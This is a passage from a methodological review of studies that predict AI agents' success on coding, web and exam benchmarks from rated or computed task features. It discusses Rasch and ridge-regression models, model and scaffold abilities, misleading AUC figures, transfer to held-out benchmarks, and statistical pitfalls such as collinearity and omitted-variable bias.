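*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested AI labels on 37 annotation tasks and found that they reversed the direction of an effect in 4 to 16% of cases. On several tasks where the labels were highly accurate, the risk of a wrong conclusion was still above 50%. The paper did not test the ADeLe ratings, but the same danger applies to them. If GPT-4o's errors are related to how hard a question looks, its ratings can agree well with human judgement and predict success, yet still give the wrong weight to novelty.

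A related method has had mixed results outside question answering. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) covers AI agents in simulated social situations where the participants' interests partly conflict. The researchers labeled each situation's demands without using the ADeLe rubrics, then inferred ability profiles from those labels. For some agents, every model they fitted predicted worse than a simple baseline. They also kept only labels that were associated with lower scores, which can discard a demand whose effect is visible only when the other demands are held fixed.

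*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) replaces the rule of thumb behind the original scale levels with human success rates on real test questions, which a language model helps adjust to the world population. This matters because weights per level are hard to compare if one step on the knowledge scale is much bigger than one step on the reasoning scale.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the rubrics to study propensities, meaning what an AI system tends to do rather than what it can do. In the post *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author of the original study recommends this extension for safety testing, but acknowledges being probably biased in the method's favour. In *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model rates a problem on a similar set of 16 demands before solving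 it, then receives guidance on the four highest.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the rubric method to jobs. It estimates an AI agent's abilities from annotated benchmark questions and combines these estimates with experts' ratings of how important each ability is for a workplace task to produce a suitability score. The weights in that score are the experts' opinions about the work, so they could differ considerably from the weights that best predict where AI fails.

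## Which features predict what coding agents can do?

Ge and colleagues rated coding tasks in which an AI agent reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they rated checkability, or how hard it is to verify a solution. They also rated atypicality and required knowledge, so their data could in principle show whether checkability matters when those two are held fixed. They found that the features together predict success fairly well, but their paper doesn't include the weights of individual features.

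The study covers four benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the agent has to fix reported problems in real software. Pro is harder and draws on more varied projects. In GSO, the agent has to speed up a program, and it succeeds only if the program still works correctly and runs at least 95% as fast as an expert's version. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of varied tasks at a computer's command line. Ge and colleagues took the agents' results from public sources. One reason to predict results is the cost of running an agent, which is typically $350 to $500 for all of SWE-bench Verified.

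### Ridge regression

Ge and colleagues worked in two stages. They first fitted the Rasch model to the table of successes and failures, which gave every task a difficulty. They then treated these difficulties as known and looked for the weights that best reproduce them from the features, by making this quantity as small as possible:

sum over tasks of (difficulty − b − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ − …)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + …)

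The first part is the squared error of an ordinary regression. The second part is a penalty on large weights, and a regression that includes it is called ridge regression. A feature gets a large weight only if that weight reduces the squared error by more than it increases the penalty.

Suppose there are 400 tasks and one feature, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an ordinary regression gives the feature a weight of 0.50, a ridge regression with λ = 100 gives it 0.40. If the analyst accidentally includes the feature twice, ordinary regression has no unique answer, because weights of 0.5 and 0 fit as well as weights of 5 and −4.5. Ridge regression gives each copy 0.22. This stability is useful for prediction, but when two features overlap, their weights partly reflect the penalty. Ge and colleagues chose λ by testing different values on parts of the fitting data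 they had set aside.

The method predicts success on a new task by calculating the task's difficulty from its features and putting that into the Rasch formula with the agent's known ability. Fitting both stages at once made little difference to accuracy.

### Separating the model from its scaffold

A coding agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software through which the model acts. The scaffold supplies tools, instructions and often a way to search the code. Ge and colleagues gave each part its own ability:

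P(success) = sigmoid(model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty)

In the fit to all four benchmarks, the model Claude Opus 4.5 has an ability of 2.6 and the scaffold Claude Code has −0.7, for a combined ability of 1.9. The formula then predicts an 82% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for SWE-bench Pro (0.4) and 27% on a task of average difficulty for GSO (2.9). Scoring models and scaffolds separately makes it possible to put the benchmarks on one scale, because few agents appear on several leaderboards but many models and scaffolds do. It also makes it possible to predict results for new combinations of models and scaffolds already in the data. On SWE-bench Verified, these predictions had an AUC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a baseline that uses only each task's average success rate.

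The formula assumes that a scaffold helps every model by the same amount in log-odds, but other results contradict this. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Switching the scaffold from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 33.6% to 53.0%, but Claude Sonnet 4's only from 66.6% to 70.4%. In log-odds, the gain was 0.80 for the older model and 0.18 for the newer one. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) compares the same two scaffolds on 7,102 tasks with a Qwen3.5 model, and there SWE-agent did better, by 47% to 33%. Different versions of the scaffolds may explain some of the difference. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, also found that a scaffold's effect depends strongly on the model. On their 242 coding tasks, changing the scaffold moved a single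 model's success rate by up to 8.4 percentage points. Scaffold abilities are also poorly measured, since 46 of the 72 scaffolds in Ge and colleagues' data occur only once.

Task difficulty carries over between scaffolds better than the scaffolds' own rankings do. In the Qwen3.5 comparison, the tasks' success rates under the two scaffolds had a rank correlation of 0.67. Task features can therefore predict a good deal about success without information about the scaffold, though not everything.

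### The 15 features

| Source | Features |
|---|---|
| Problem statement (10) | Hints at the solution; domain knowledge; logical reasoning; atypicality; verification difficulty; how specifically the error is described; debugging complexity; codebase scope; whether similar problems have known solutions; risk of side effects |
| Tests (1) | How well the tests cover unusual cases |
| Reference solution (1) | Solution complexity |
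| Repository (3) | Size of the codebase; how concentrated the fix is; complexity of the programming languages |

Claude Opus 4.6 rated the first 12 features from the text of each task, mostly on scales from 1 to 5. Codebase scope, for example, runs from a single file or function to the whole system, and solution complexity runs from a one-line change to a new architecture. GPT-5.4 rated the three repository features after exploring the code with its own commands.

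The features are less separate than they appear in the table. Claude saw the tests and the reference solution even when it rated the problem statement. Its instructions also began with the purpose of the ratings, which was to predict the task's difficulty, and for Terminal-Bench they included the benchmark's own label of easy, medium or hard. A general impression of difficulty could therefore have influenced every rating, including the one for verification.

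Ge and colleagues picked these 15 features by hand from a list of 28 because they were useful on all four benchmarks. They chose them using a different random split of the tasks from the one in the final test, but the tasks were the same, so the results may slightly overstate how well the features predict success.

### Accuracy on held-out tasks

For each benchmark, Ge and colleagues fitted the weights on four fifths of the tasks and predicted results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every task had a prediction.

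| AUC | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Rated features | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Text embeddings | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Features and embeddings | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Rasch model fitted to all results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

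The baseline uses no information about the tasks, so it beats guessing only because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. The last row is a ceiling because that model was fitted to the results it predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, the rated features close 54% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. On the other three benchmarks they close 30% to 33%, so the ratings, or the way the regression combines them, miss most of what separates hard tasks from easy ones there. Predictions are even less accurate for a benchmark left out of the fitting entirely.

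The embeddings come from a language model given the task, the reference solution and a question about the task's difficulty. Ge and colleagues tried 17 such models on SWE-bench Verified and kept the best. Embeddings predicted better than the ratings only on SWE-bench Pro, and adding them to the ratings gained at most 0.02. The 15 ratings therefore hold about as much usable information as the embeddings, which are much longer lists of numbers with no known individual meanings.

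### Removing sources of information

Ge and colleagues also tested how much each source contributes. When they removed the tests or the solution, they had Claude rate the tasks again without seeing that source. For each version, they then selected the 15 remaining features with the largest ridge weights, so the AUCs with all sources differ slightly from those above.

| Sources | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
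|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| Without repository | 0.840 | 0.732 | 0.775 | 0.797 |
| Without tests | 0.837 | 0.735 | 0.766 | 0.798 |
| Without solution | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| Problem statement only | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |

The solution matters most on GSO, where removing it lowers the AUC from 0.774 to 0.728. This is likely because a GSO task gives the rater little more than a function name and a script that measures the function's speed, while the solution shows what kind of optimisation the expert needed. On SWE-bench Pro, the repository and the tests matter more than the solution. On Terminal-Bench, no source matters much, and even the problem statement alone gives an AUC of 0.789. The benchmark's difficulty label may have contributed to this, if Claude still saw it in the reduced versions.

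The sources overlap on SWE-bench Verified. Removing the repository, the tests or the solution alone lowers the AUC by between 0.005 and 0.012. Removing all three together lowers it by 0.059, compared with 0.025 for the sum of the separate losses. The value of a source therefore depends on what else the predictor has. Adding the tests to the problem statement and repository raises the AUC by 0.036, but adding them when the solution is also available raises it by only 0.008.

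These experiments test sources of information, and each one changes several things at once, so a drop in AUC cannot be attributed to any single feature. For example, without the solution, the rater can no longer judge solution complexity. Its ratings of verification difficulty and domain knowledge may also change, and another feature may replace solution complexity among the 15.

### The missing weights

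Ge and colleagues must have calculated feature weights, because they ranked features by weight in the removal tests. Unless they report those weights, readers can't tell whether verification difficulty still predicts failure once solution complexity is included. The AUCs would look the same whether the weight on verification difficulty was substantial, zero, or opposite in sign to what Greenblatt's argument implies.

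This gap should be easy to fill because Ge and colleagues link to public code, print their rating instructions in full and use public results. Other researchers could repeat the ratings if necessary and refit the regression. The most useful additional figures would be the weight of verification difficulty on each benchmark and how much accuracy falls when only that feature is removed. A fair test would also need raters to judge verification difficulty without seeing the solution.

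### Counting lines and files

A program can count the lines and files that a reference solution changes, the folders in a repository, or the words in an instruction. These counts are reproducible and aren't influenced by how hard a task looks to a rater. But they are poor measures of how easily a solution can be checked or whether a task needs new ideas, so they mainly show how much of a task's difficulty comes from its size and layout.

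Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, measured 54 features of 45,769 tasks. One agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, had attempted each task about five times on average. They used the features to predict whether the agent succeeded at least once on each task.

| Features | AUC |
|---|---|
| Reference solution (13) | 0.846 |
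| Repository (14) | 0.839 |
| Wording of the instruction (27) | 0.599 |
| Solution and repository | 0.861 |
| All 54 | 0.863 |

The strongest individual predictors were the number of lines the solution deletes, the number of separate places it edits and the distance between those places. Higher values of all three were associated with failure. Al-Haque and Johnson ranked features with SHAP values, which divide each prediction into one contribution per feature. Before fitting the model, they dropped nine features that the others could predict almost perfectly, including the total number of files changed, so a feature's absence from the ranking doesn't show that it is unimportant. The SHAP contributions describe what the fitted model uses and are not independent weights.

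The AUC of 0.863 is not directly comparable with Ge and colleagues' 0.840, which includes differences between agents. It may also be too high for unfamiliar software. The tasks come from 1,553 repositories, about 29 tasks each, and Al-Haque and Johnson divided them at random between fitting and testing, so nearly every test task probably had others from the same repository in the fitting data. A repository's exact file count and size can identify it, which lets a model learn that tasks from this project usually fail without learning that large projects are hard. A method based on decision trees can use these identifying values much better than a weighted sum such as logistic regression, which reached an AUC of only 0.750. Al-Haque and Johnson interpret that gap as a sign that the features have non-linear effects. Testing only on repositories left out of the fitting data would show which explanation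 is right.

*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) tested six agents on 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. Of seven measures of the reference solution, how evenly it spreads its edits over several files had the strongest link with failure for all six agents. Another measure, which the paper calls novelty, is the share of changed lines that are additions. It has little to do with new ideas, since it only records whether an edit adds or replaces code. Failures were concentrated in the middle of its range. On one benchmark, nearly every solution consists of additions because its makers created the tasks by deleting code for the agent to restore. The analysis did not adjust for the benchmark, so some of these links may only reflect differences in difficulty between benchmarks.

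The effect of a task's type can be confused with the effect of its size in the same way. In *RealSWE* (2026), every model completed fewer requests for new features than bug fixes, but the reference solutions for new features were also longer, at 187 lines versus 82 for bug fixes.

### When small changes defeat every agent

Size does not explain why agents fail some tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of the 19 agents solved, although each reference solution changes at most ten lines in one file and human annotators estimated that each task would take less than an hour. They compared these with 25 tasks of similar size that every agent solved. Of the 90 features they measured, five differed significantly between the groups. Chance alone would produce four or five such differences, but two of the five were too large to dismiss easily, and both concerned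 how many tests the solution had to pass.

One of the remaining differences doesn't fit easily with the simple view that agents do better when they can check their work. Code that reproduces the bug, which an agent can use to test its fix, accompanied 67% of the unsolved tasks and only 24% of the solved ones. When Mehtiyev and Assunção read the best agents' attempts, they found that the agent had located the right file every time. In ten of the 12 cases, it had misjudged where or how broadly to change the code, often fixing a symptom and not the cause. Its changes passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. Being able to run a check evidently helps less when the check covers only the symptom. However, the 12 tasks are an extreme sample because they were chosen for having defeated every agent, and some may have hidden tests that require more than the instructions do.

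*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) also examines unstated requirements, using 43 cases from company software. Eight models averaged 75% on cases where less than a quarter of the requirements were implicit or had to be derived, and 57% on cases where more than half were. The correlation between implicit requirements and score (−0.41) is no longer significant after correcting for the twelve features tested. None of four measures of task size had a clear link with the score, but with so few cases, a correlation weaker than about 0.3 would be hard to detect. The result for implicit requirements is consistent with METR's decision to count unstated requirements as a form of messiness, but a larger study is needed to test it.

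### Agents that use web pages

Early work on web agents used similar counts. In *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023) combined simple web tasks into longer ones. The average success rate of agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell from 94% on the simple tasks to 25% on the combined ones. Instruction length and page complexity were useful indicators of performance on the combined tasks.

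Later evidence suggests that the kind of step matters more than the number of steps, which a regression on step count alone would miss. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several websites, measures a task's complexity by counting its difficult actions and acts of perception, and high and low scores occur across the whole range of complexity. Some actions scored very low, such as selecting a date range (0.11 out of 1), and misreading one chart can ruin an otherwise simple task.

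The effect of a page's layout also depends on how the agent sees the page. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,910 short tasks, such as setting a filter in a table. The researchers replayed a person's solution to each task and used a program to measure 24 features, including the size of the target and the spacing around it. GPT-5 mini completed 83% of the tasks when it had a screenshot and a text description of the page's elements, but only 49% when it had the screenshot alone and had to click by coordinates. Such gaps were much wider on cluttered or tightly spaced pages. No single weight for clutter therefore works for all agents, and a formula that only subtracts difficulty from ability can't represent this.

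Tasks generated with chosen features could separate the effects of those features better than existing tasks can. In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 934 web tasks and set seven kinds of difficulty in each to one of three levels, including navigation depth, visual complexity and reasoning. Average success was 74% at the easiest overall level, 55% at the middle level and 28% at the hardest. But the overall level restricts the seven component levels, so a task that is hard overall tends to be hard in several ways. Drawing the seven levels independently would have made the weight of each much easier to estimate.

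## How well do the predictions carry over to unfamiliar benchmarks?

Zhou et al. and Ge et al. obtained most of their accuracy figures on benchmarks whose other tasks the predictive model had already learned from. There, a model can do well partly by recognising the benchmark, which doesn't help with a new one. In a stricter test, researchers fit the model without any results from a held-out benchmark, then try to predict those results. This is also closer to practical use, because someone who designs a benchmark or gives AI a new kind of work has no results yet.

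### Ranking tasks within a benchmark

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) ran this test on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, using the results of 497 agents, each a combination of a model and a scaffold. The benchmarks cover coding, web navigation, office work, cybersecurity, competition mathematics and other areas. They include METR's HCAST and RE-Bench, as well as the four coding benchmarks that Ge and colleagues studied.

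Krsteski and Meyer computed their features instead of rating tasks with a rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the description of each task and wrote up to 4,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning about it. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, then went through this text and estimated, at every point, how probable each possible next token was. The main feature is the entropy of these probabilities:

H = −Σ p · log p

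Entropy is 0 when the model gives one token all the probability, 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 1.39 when four are. High entropy means the reasoning is hard to predict, which may be a sign of an unusual or intricate task. The other features include the length and structure of the description and an embedding of the reasoning. The full set adds four more scoring models and the differences between them, for a total of 217 numbers per task.

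The quantity to predict is a task's Rasch difficulty, standardised within its benchmark:

standardised difficulty = (difficulty − benchmark's average) ÷ benchmark's standard deviation

For SWE-bench Verified, the published figures imply an average difficulty of about −1.07 and a standard deviation of about 2.5, so a task of difficulty 2.58 has a standardised difficulty of 1.46. Standardising gives every benchmark an average of 0, so recognising the benchmark is no longer enough to predict a task's difficulty. However, the predictions only rank tasks within a benchmark. To turn them into probabilities of success, a forecaster would also have to know how hard the new benchmark is overall.

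The table shows rank correlations between predicted and actual difficulty, where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Features | Familiar benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Text embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Token entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The appendix has somewhat higher figures for the full set, 0.454 on familiar benchmarks and 0.277 on held-out ones. It divides the tasks into 10 groups for the familiar test, while the main text uses 50. The number of groups can't explain the difference on held-out benchmarks, because both versions leave out one benchmark at a time, so something else in the set-up must also differ. By the appendix's figures, the model picks the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time if the benchmark is familiar and 60% if it is not.

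Results also vary widely between benchmarks. The standard deviation of the held-out correlations is 0.259, almost as large as their average, so on a few benchmarks the ranking was probably useless or even backwards. Some of this variation is chance, because RE-Bench has only a handful of problems, which makes its correlation very imprecise.

More flexible methods did not help with new benchmarks. A random forest had the highest correlation on familiar benchmarks (0.475) and the lowest on held-out ones (0.130), where plain linear regression did best (0.295). With 217 features to choose from, a random forest can easily learn patterns that hold in only one benchmark.

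Human time, a single measured feature, appears to carry over better than any of these combinations. For the 1,676 tasks with a recorded human time, Krsteski and Meyer fitted a straight line that predicts human time from difficulty. A rising straight line keeps the tasks in the same order, so the result is the rank correlation between difficulty and human time. This averaged 0.464 on held-out benchmarks, higher than the 217 computed features achieved, although on a smaller set of tasks. However, Krsteski and Meyer estimate that computing the features takes only a twenty-fifth of the tokens needed to run agents ten times on each task.

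### Broken and memorised tasks

Once agents have attempted a task, the error in its predicted difficulty may be informative too:

error = observed standardised difficulty − predicted standardised difficulty

A large positive error means agents found the task harder than expected, perhaps because its description lacks necessary information or its tests reject correct solutions. A negative error means they found it easier, perhaps because the models had seen the solution in training.

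Krsteski and Meyer illustrate this with two SWE-bench Verified tasks from an OpenAI audit. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It also found evidence that models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks during training. Both example tasks involve Django, a framework for building websites.

| Task | Audit finding | Success rate | Observed | Predicted | Error |
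|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-14725 | Description lacks information | 9% | 1.46 | 0.05 | +1.41 |
| django-11451 | Contaminated | 72% | −0.51 | 0.05 | −0.56 |

Both errors have the expected sign, but the example is weak evidence for the method. The two tasks had the same predicted difficulty, so sorting all the tasks by success rate would have singled out these two equally well. An error of −0.56 is also unremarkable. If the correlation between predicted and observed difficulty is about 0.4, a typical error is about 0.9, and roughly a quarter of tasks would be at least this much easier than predicted.

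A better test would compare flawed and sound tasks with similar success rates to see whether the flawed ones have larger prediction errors. Even then, most large errors might come from real difficulties that the features miss. The method also can't screen a new benchmark in advance, because it needs the agents' results.

### Why a high AUC can mislead

AUC compares a random success with a random failure, and the two may come from different agents. Suppose one agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and another on 10%. A model that ignores the tasks and always gives the first agent the higher probability has an AUC of 0.90, because most successes belong to the first agent and most failures to the second.

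The Rasch formula shows why. If an agent of ability θ succeeds on a task of predicted difficulty d, and an agent of ability θ′ fails on a task of predicted difficulty d′, then, apart from ties,

AUC = P(θ − d > θ′ − d′) = P(θ − θ′ > d − d′)

When every task has the same predicted difficulty, the right-hand side of the last inequality is 0 and the AUC depends only on the agents. Krsteski and Meyer measured how much this matters by combining their agents' fitted abilities with different sets of difficulties.

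| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUC |
|---|---|
| Its own fitted difficulty | 0.937 |
| The average difficulty of its benchmark | 0.806 |
| The same value for every task | 0.715 |
| The fitted difficulty of a random other task | 0.610 |

A predictor that gives every task the same difficulty still achieves an AUC of 0.715, and one that uses benchmark averages achieves 0.806 without ranking tasks within a benchmark. An AUC of 0.8 could therefore come from information about individual tasks or only from knowing which benchmark each task belongs to. To interpret it, readers need to know how a predictor without task features scores on the same data.

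### Coding benchmarks

Ge and colleagues do report such a baseline. They fitted their model to three of their four coding benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth, which was either SWE-bench Pro or GSO. Each test contains tasks from only one benchmark, so differences between benchmarks cannot raise the AUC, but differences between agents can. The baseline therefore uses only the average success rate of each agent's language model to make predictions.

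The percentages show how much of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling each method closes. For the rated features on SWE-bench Pro, this is (0.696 − 0.571) ÷ (0.913 − 0.571), or about 37%.

| Method | SWE-bench Pro | GSO |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.571 | 0.637 |
| Text embeddings | 0.667 (28%) | 0.724 (32%) |
| Rated features | 0.696 (37%) | 0.743 (39%) |
| Features and embeddings | 0.674 (30%) | 0.719 (30%) |
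| Ceiling | 0.913 | 0.912 |

Ge and colleagues describe such predictions as a coarse first estimate to refine as results come in. The estimate is especially coarse for GSO, where the gain from the rated features has a 95% interval of 0.040 to 0.166, or about 15% to 60% of the gap.

The rated features close 37% and 39% of the gap here, compared with 30% to 33% when these benchmarks were familiar. Their AUC is lower, but the baseline's AUC dropped further. The baseline uses a model's raw success rate on the other benchmarks, so a model that faced mostly hard benchmarks, or ran in poor scaffolds, looks weaker than it is. Ge and colleagues' method corrects for both. Some of the features' apparent advantage over the baseline may therefore come from better estimates of the models' abilities and not from the task features. A fairer baseline would use the same estimated abilities and give every task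 the same difficulty.

SWE-bench Pro is also a fairly easy test of transfer, because its format closely resembles that of SWE-bench Verified, one of the three benchmarks used for fitting.

### Exam-style questions

Zhou and colleagues fitted a separate assessor for each language model, so differences in ability between models cannot raise the AUC. Differences between benchmarks still can in the familiar test, which mixes questions from all 20 benchmarks. An assessor given only each benchmark's average success rate would probably do well on that test, but Zhou and colleagues compare their results with a model's overall average instead.

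They also ran two harder tests. One left whole kinds of question out of the fitting data, although other kinds from the same benchmark could remain. The other left out whole benchmarks. The table combines their main results with results for smaller sets of ratings, taken from the supplement to the *Nature* version.

| Input to the assessor | Familiar benchmarks | New kinds of question | Held-out benchmarks |
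|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 measures | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The six most important measures | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Question text, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Question text, word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

(The supplement appears to swap the captions of its two tables on the difficulty rating. The figures here follow the comparison values printed in those captions.)

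The fine-tuned model matches the 19 measures on familiar benchmarks but falls behind by 0.055 on held-out ones. Its probabilities also become less reliable, with an average calibration error of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for the ratings.

Word embeddings do worst. For GPT-4o, their AUC drops from 0.852 to 0.398, which means that they tend to predict a higher chance of success on tasks the model fails than on tasks it solves. The design of the test may be partly responsible. Leaving out an easy benchmark lowers the average success rate in the remaining data, and leaving out a hard one raises it. An assessor with no useful information can only predict that average, so it predicts less success on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. If the AUC combines several held-out benchmarks, such an assessor scores below 0.5.

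Predictions from the ratings themselves carry over less well for reasoning models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, their AUC falls from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o and from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a shortage of very hard questions and partly to benchmarks sharing few combinations of demands. Today's leading models are reasoning models far more capable than o1, so the o1 result is probably a better guide than the GPT-4o result to how well the method would work now.

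On held-out benchmarks, GPT-4o's overall difficulty rating alone provides most of the full demand profile's predictive power. It has an AUC of 0.699 and achieves 81% of the profile's improvement over guessing, up from 68% on familiar benchmarks. The profile's AUC advantage over the single rating shrinks from 0.110 on familiar benchmarks to 0.048 on held-out ones. Using all 19 measures instead of the six most important adds only 0.005.

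The evidence for novelty and length is weaker on held-out benchmarks. Atypicality, volume and unguessability together lose 40% of their improvement over guessing there, while the full set of measures loses 27%. Part of their accuracy on familiar benchmarks may therefore have come from identifying the benchmark. Adding them to the other 16 measures still raises the held-out AUC from 0.731 to 0.747.

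### Do ratings carry over better than embeddings?

In the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues emphasise that demand ratings outperform methods based on question text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. The size of the advantage depends heavily on which text-based method is used for comparison. Ratings beat averaged word embeddings, a crude summary of a question, by 0.267. When Ge and colleagues used embeddings from a much more capable language model, ratings led by only 0.029 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.019 on GSO, and the GSO lead could easily be due to chance.

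Adding embeddings to the ratings slightly raised the AUC of Ge and colleagues' predictor on SWE-bench Pro and GSO when these benchmarks were familiar, but lowered it on both when they were held out. We would expect this if embeddings contain a lot of information that is useful only within a particular benchmark. In Krsteski and Meyer's study, embeddings lost nearly all their predictive value on held-out benchmarks, though stronger embeddings might have done better.

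Human-readable ratings therefore probably carry over modestly better than good embeddings. One likely reason is that a few coarse ratings contain less information about which benchmark a task comes from. Another is that the AI annotator already has a rough idea of what makes tasks hard, which would explain why a single difficulty rating predicts so well on new benchmarks. If the second reason is right, good predictions on a new benchmark don't show that the separate weights for checkability, novelty or knowledge are correct.

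Nobody has yet tested how well rubric ratings rank tasks within a held-out benchmark, which is the stricter test Krsteski and Meyer use. Krsteski and Meyer's data include all four of Ge and colleagues' benchmarks, so researchers could make that comparison without running more agents.

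## Why is it hard to give each feature its own weight?

The dispute over uneven performance is about the features' weights, which Zhou and colleagues and Ge and colleagues did not publish. Readers would have to interpret such weights carefully even if they had them. In a linear regression, the uncertainty of a feature's weight depends on four quantities:

standard error = s ÷ √(n × V × (1 − R²))

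The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the weight, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side. Here n is the number of tasks, V is the variance of the feature across those tasks, R² is the share of that variance that the other features predict, and s is the standard deviation of what the regression leaves unexplained. Logistic regression has a more complicated formula but behaves similarly.

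Collecting more tasks shrinks the standard error of a feature's weight. It does not help when a relevant feature is missing, when raters measured it badly, or when the analyst controlled for the wrong variable. Those mistakes change the value that the estimated weight approaches as the number of tasks grows.

### Features that occur together

The quantity 1/(1 − R²) is called the variance inflation factor. If two features have a correlation of 0.8, R² is 0.64 and the factor is 2.8. The standard error of each weight grows with the square root of the factor, so it is about 1.7 times as large as it would be without the correlation. With this correlation, 160 tasks give about as precise an estimate of either weight as 58 tasks would if the features were uncorrelated.

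Separate weights are especially hard to estimate when features are correlated. If two features are on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between their weights is three times that of the sum. A study could therefore show convincingly that checkability and familiarity together matter without showing which of them does.

Features can be collinear even when no two of them are strongly correlated. If one feature is the sum of ten unrelated features with equal variance, its correlation with each is only 0.32, but the ten together predict it perfectly (R² = 1), so its weight has no unique value in a regression that includes all eleven. For the same reason, an analyst cannot put METR's messiness score and all 16 of its labels into the same ordinary regression.

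The 2026 analysis of METR's tasks, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, uses combined labels that could be highly correlated with the labels they are built from. Suppose the AI can check its work on 80 of 160 tasks, and only four of those 80 need new ideas. Only those four tasks then distinguish the label "checkable" from "checkable, no new ideas". The two labels have a correlation of 0.95, and including both makes their standard errors about 3.2 times as large.

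### Missing features and badly rated ones

Suppose that AI success depends on how familiar a task is, with a true weight of 0.30, and not at all on whether the AI can check its work. Familiar tasks are also easier to check, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two features. (Success and both features have a standard deviation of 1.) An analyst who records only checkability finds

apparent weight = own weight + missing feature's weight × correlation = 0 + 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21

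This error is called omitted-variable bias. The 0.21 is useful for forecasting as long as familiar tasks remain the checkable ones, but giving an AI better tests would not raise its success.

Recording familiarity solves the problem only if the ratings are accurate. A rating's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between tasks rather than rating errors. If familiarity ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and the errors are random, a regression with both features gives checkability a weight of 0.12 and familiarity a weight of 0.13. Rescaling the error-prone ratings to a standard deviation of 1 raises familiarity's weight to 0.17. Tasks with the same familiarity rating still differ in true familiarity, and checkability partly predicts that difference, so the regression gives checkability some of the weight that belongs to familiarity.

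A larger study makes the false result look more convincing. With 160 independent tasks, the false weight of 0.12 would have a standard error of about 0.09, and most analysts would dismiss it. The standard error would fall to about 0.009 with 16,000 tasks, and the same weight would seem beyond doubt.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. They simulated 120 days of data in which heat was the only link between the two, then controlled for people's ratings of the heat instead of the temperature. When the ratings had a reliability of 0.4, ice cream still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of 10,000 simulations. Even a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually accept, produced false positives 25% of the time, rather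 than the intended 5%, in one scenario with 30,000 observations.

The r_WG figures for Zhou and colleagues' AI ratings do not show how reliable the ratings are in this sense. If nearly all tasks belong at level 0 or 1 of a scale, ratings can have excellent r_WG but poor reliability, because the real differences between tasks are small.

AI raters' errors may depend on how hard a task looks, which could give familiarity too much weight instead of too little. Features measured with different accuracy are also hard to compare fairly. A program can count the lines in a solution without error, but novelty ratings are rough, so a regression that includes both can attribute some of novelty's effect to line count.

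### Too little variation

For a yes/no feature, the variance V is p(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks that have the feature. V is 0.25 when half the tasks are checkable and 0.0475 when 95% are. The standard error of the feature's weight is therefore about 2.3 times as large in the second case, and matching the precision of an even split would take 5.3 times as many tasks. If 95% of a 160-task collection were checkable, there would be only eight uncheckable tasks to compare with the other 152.

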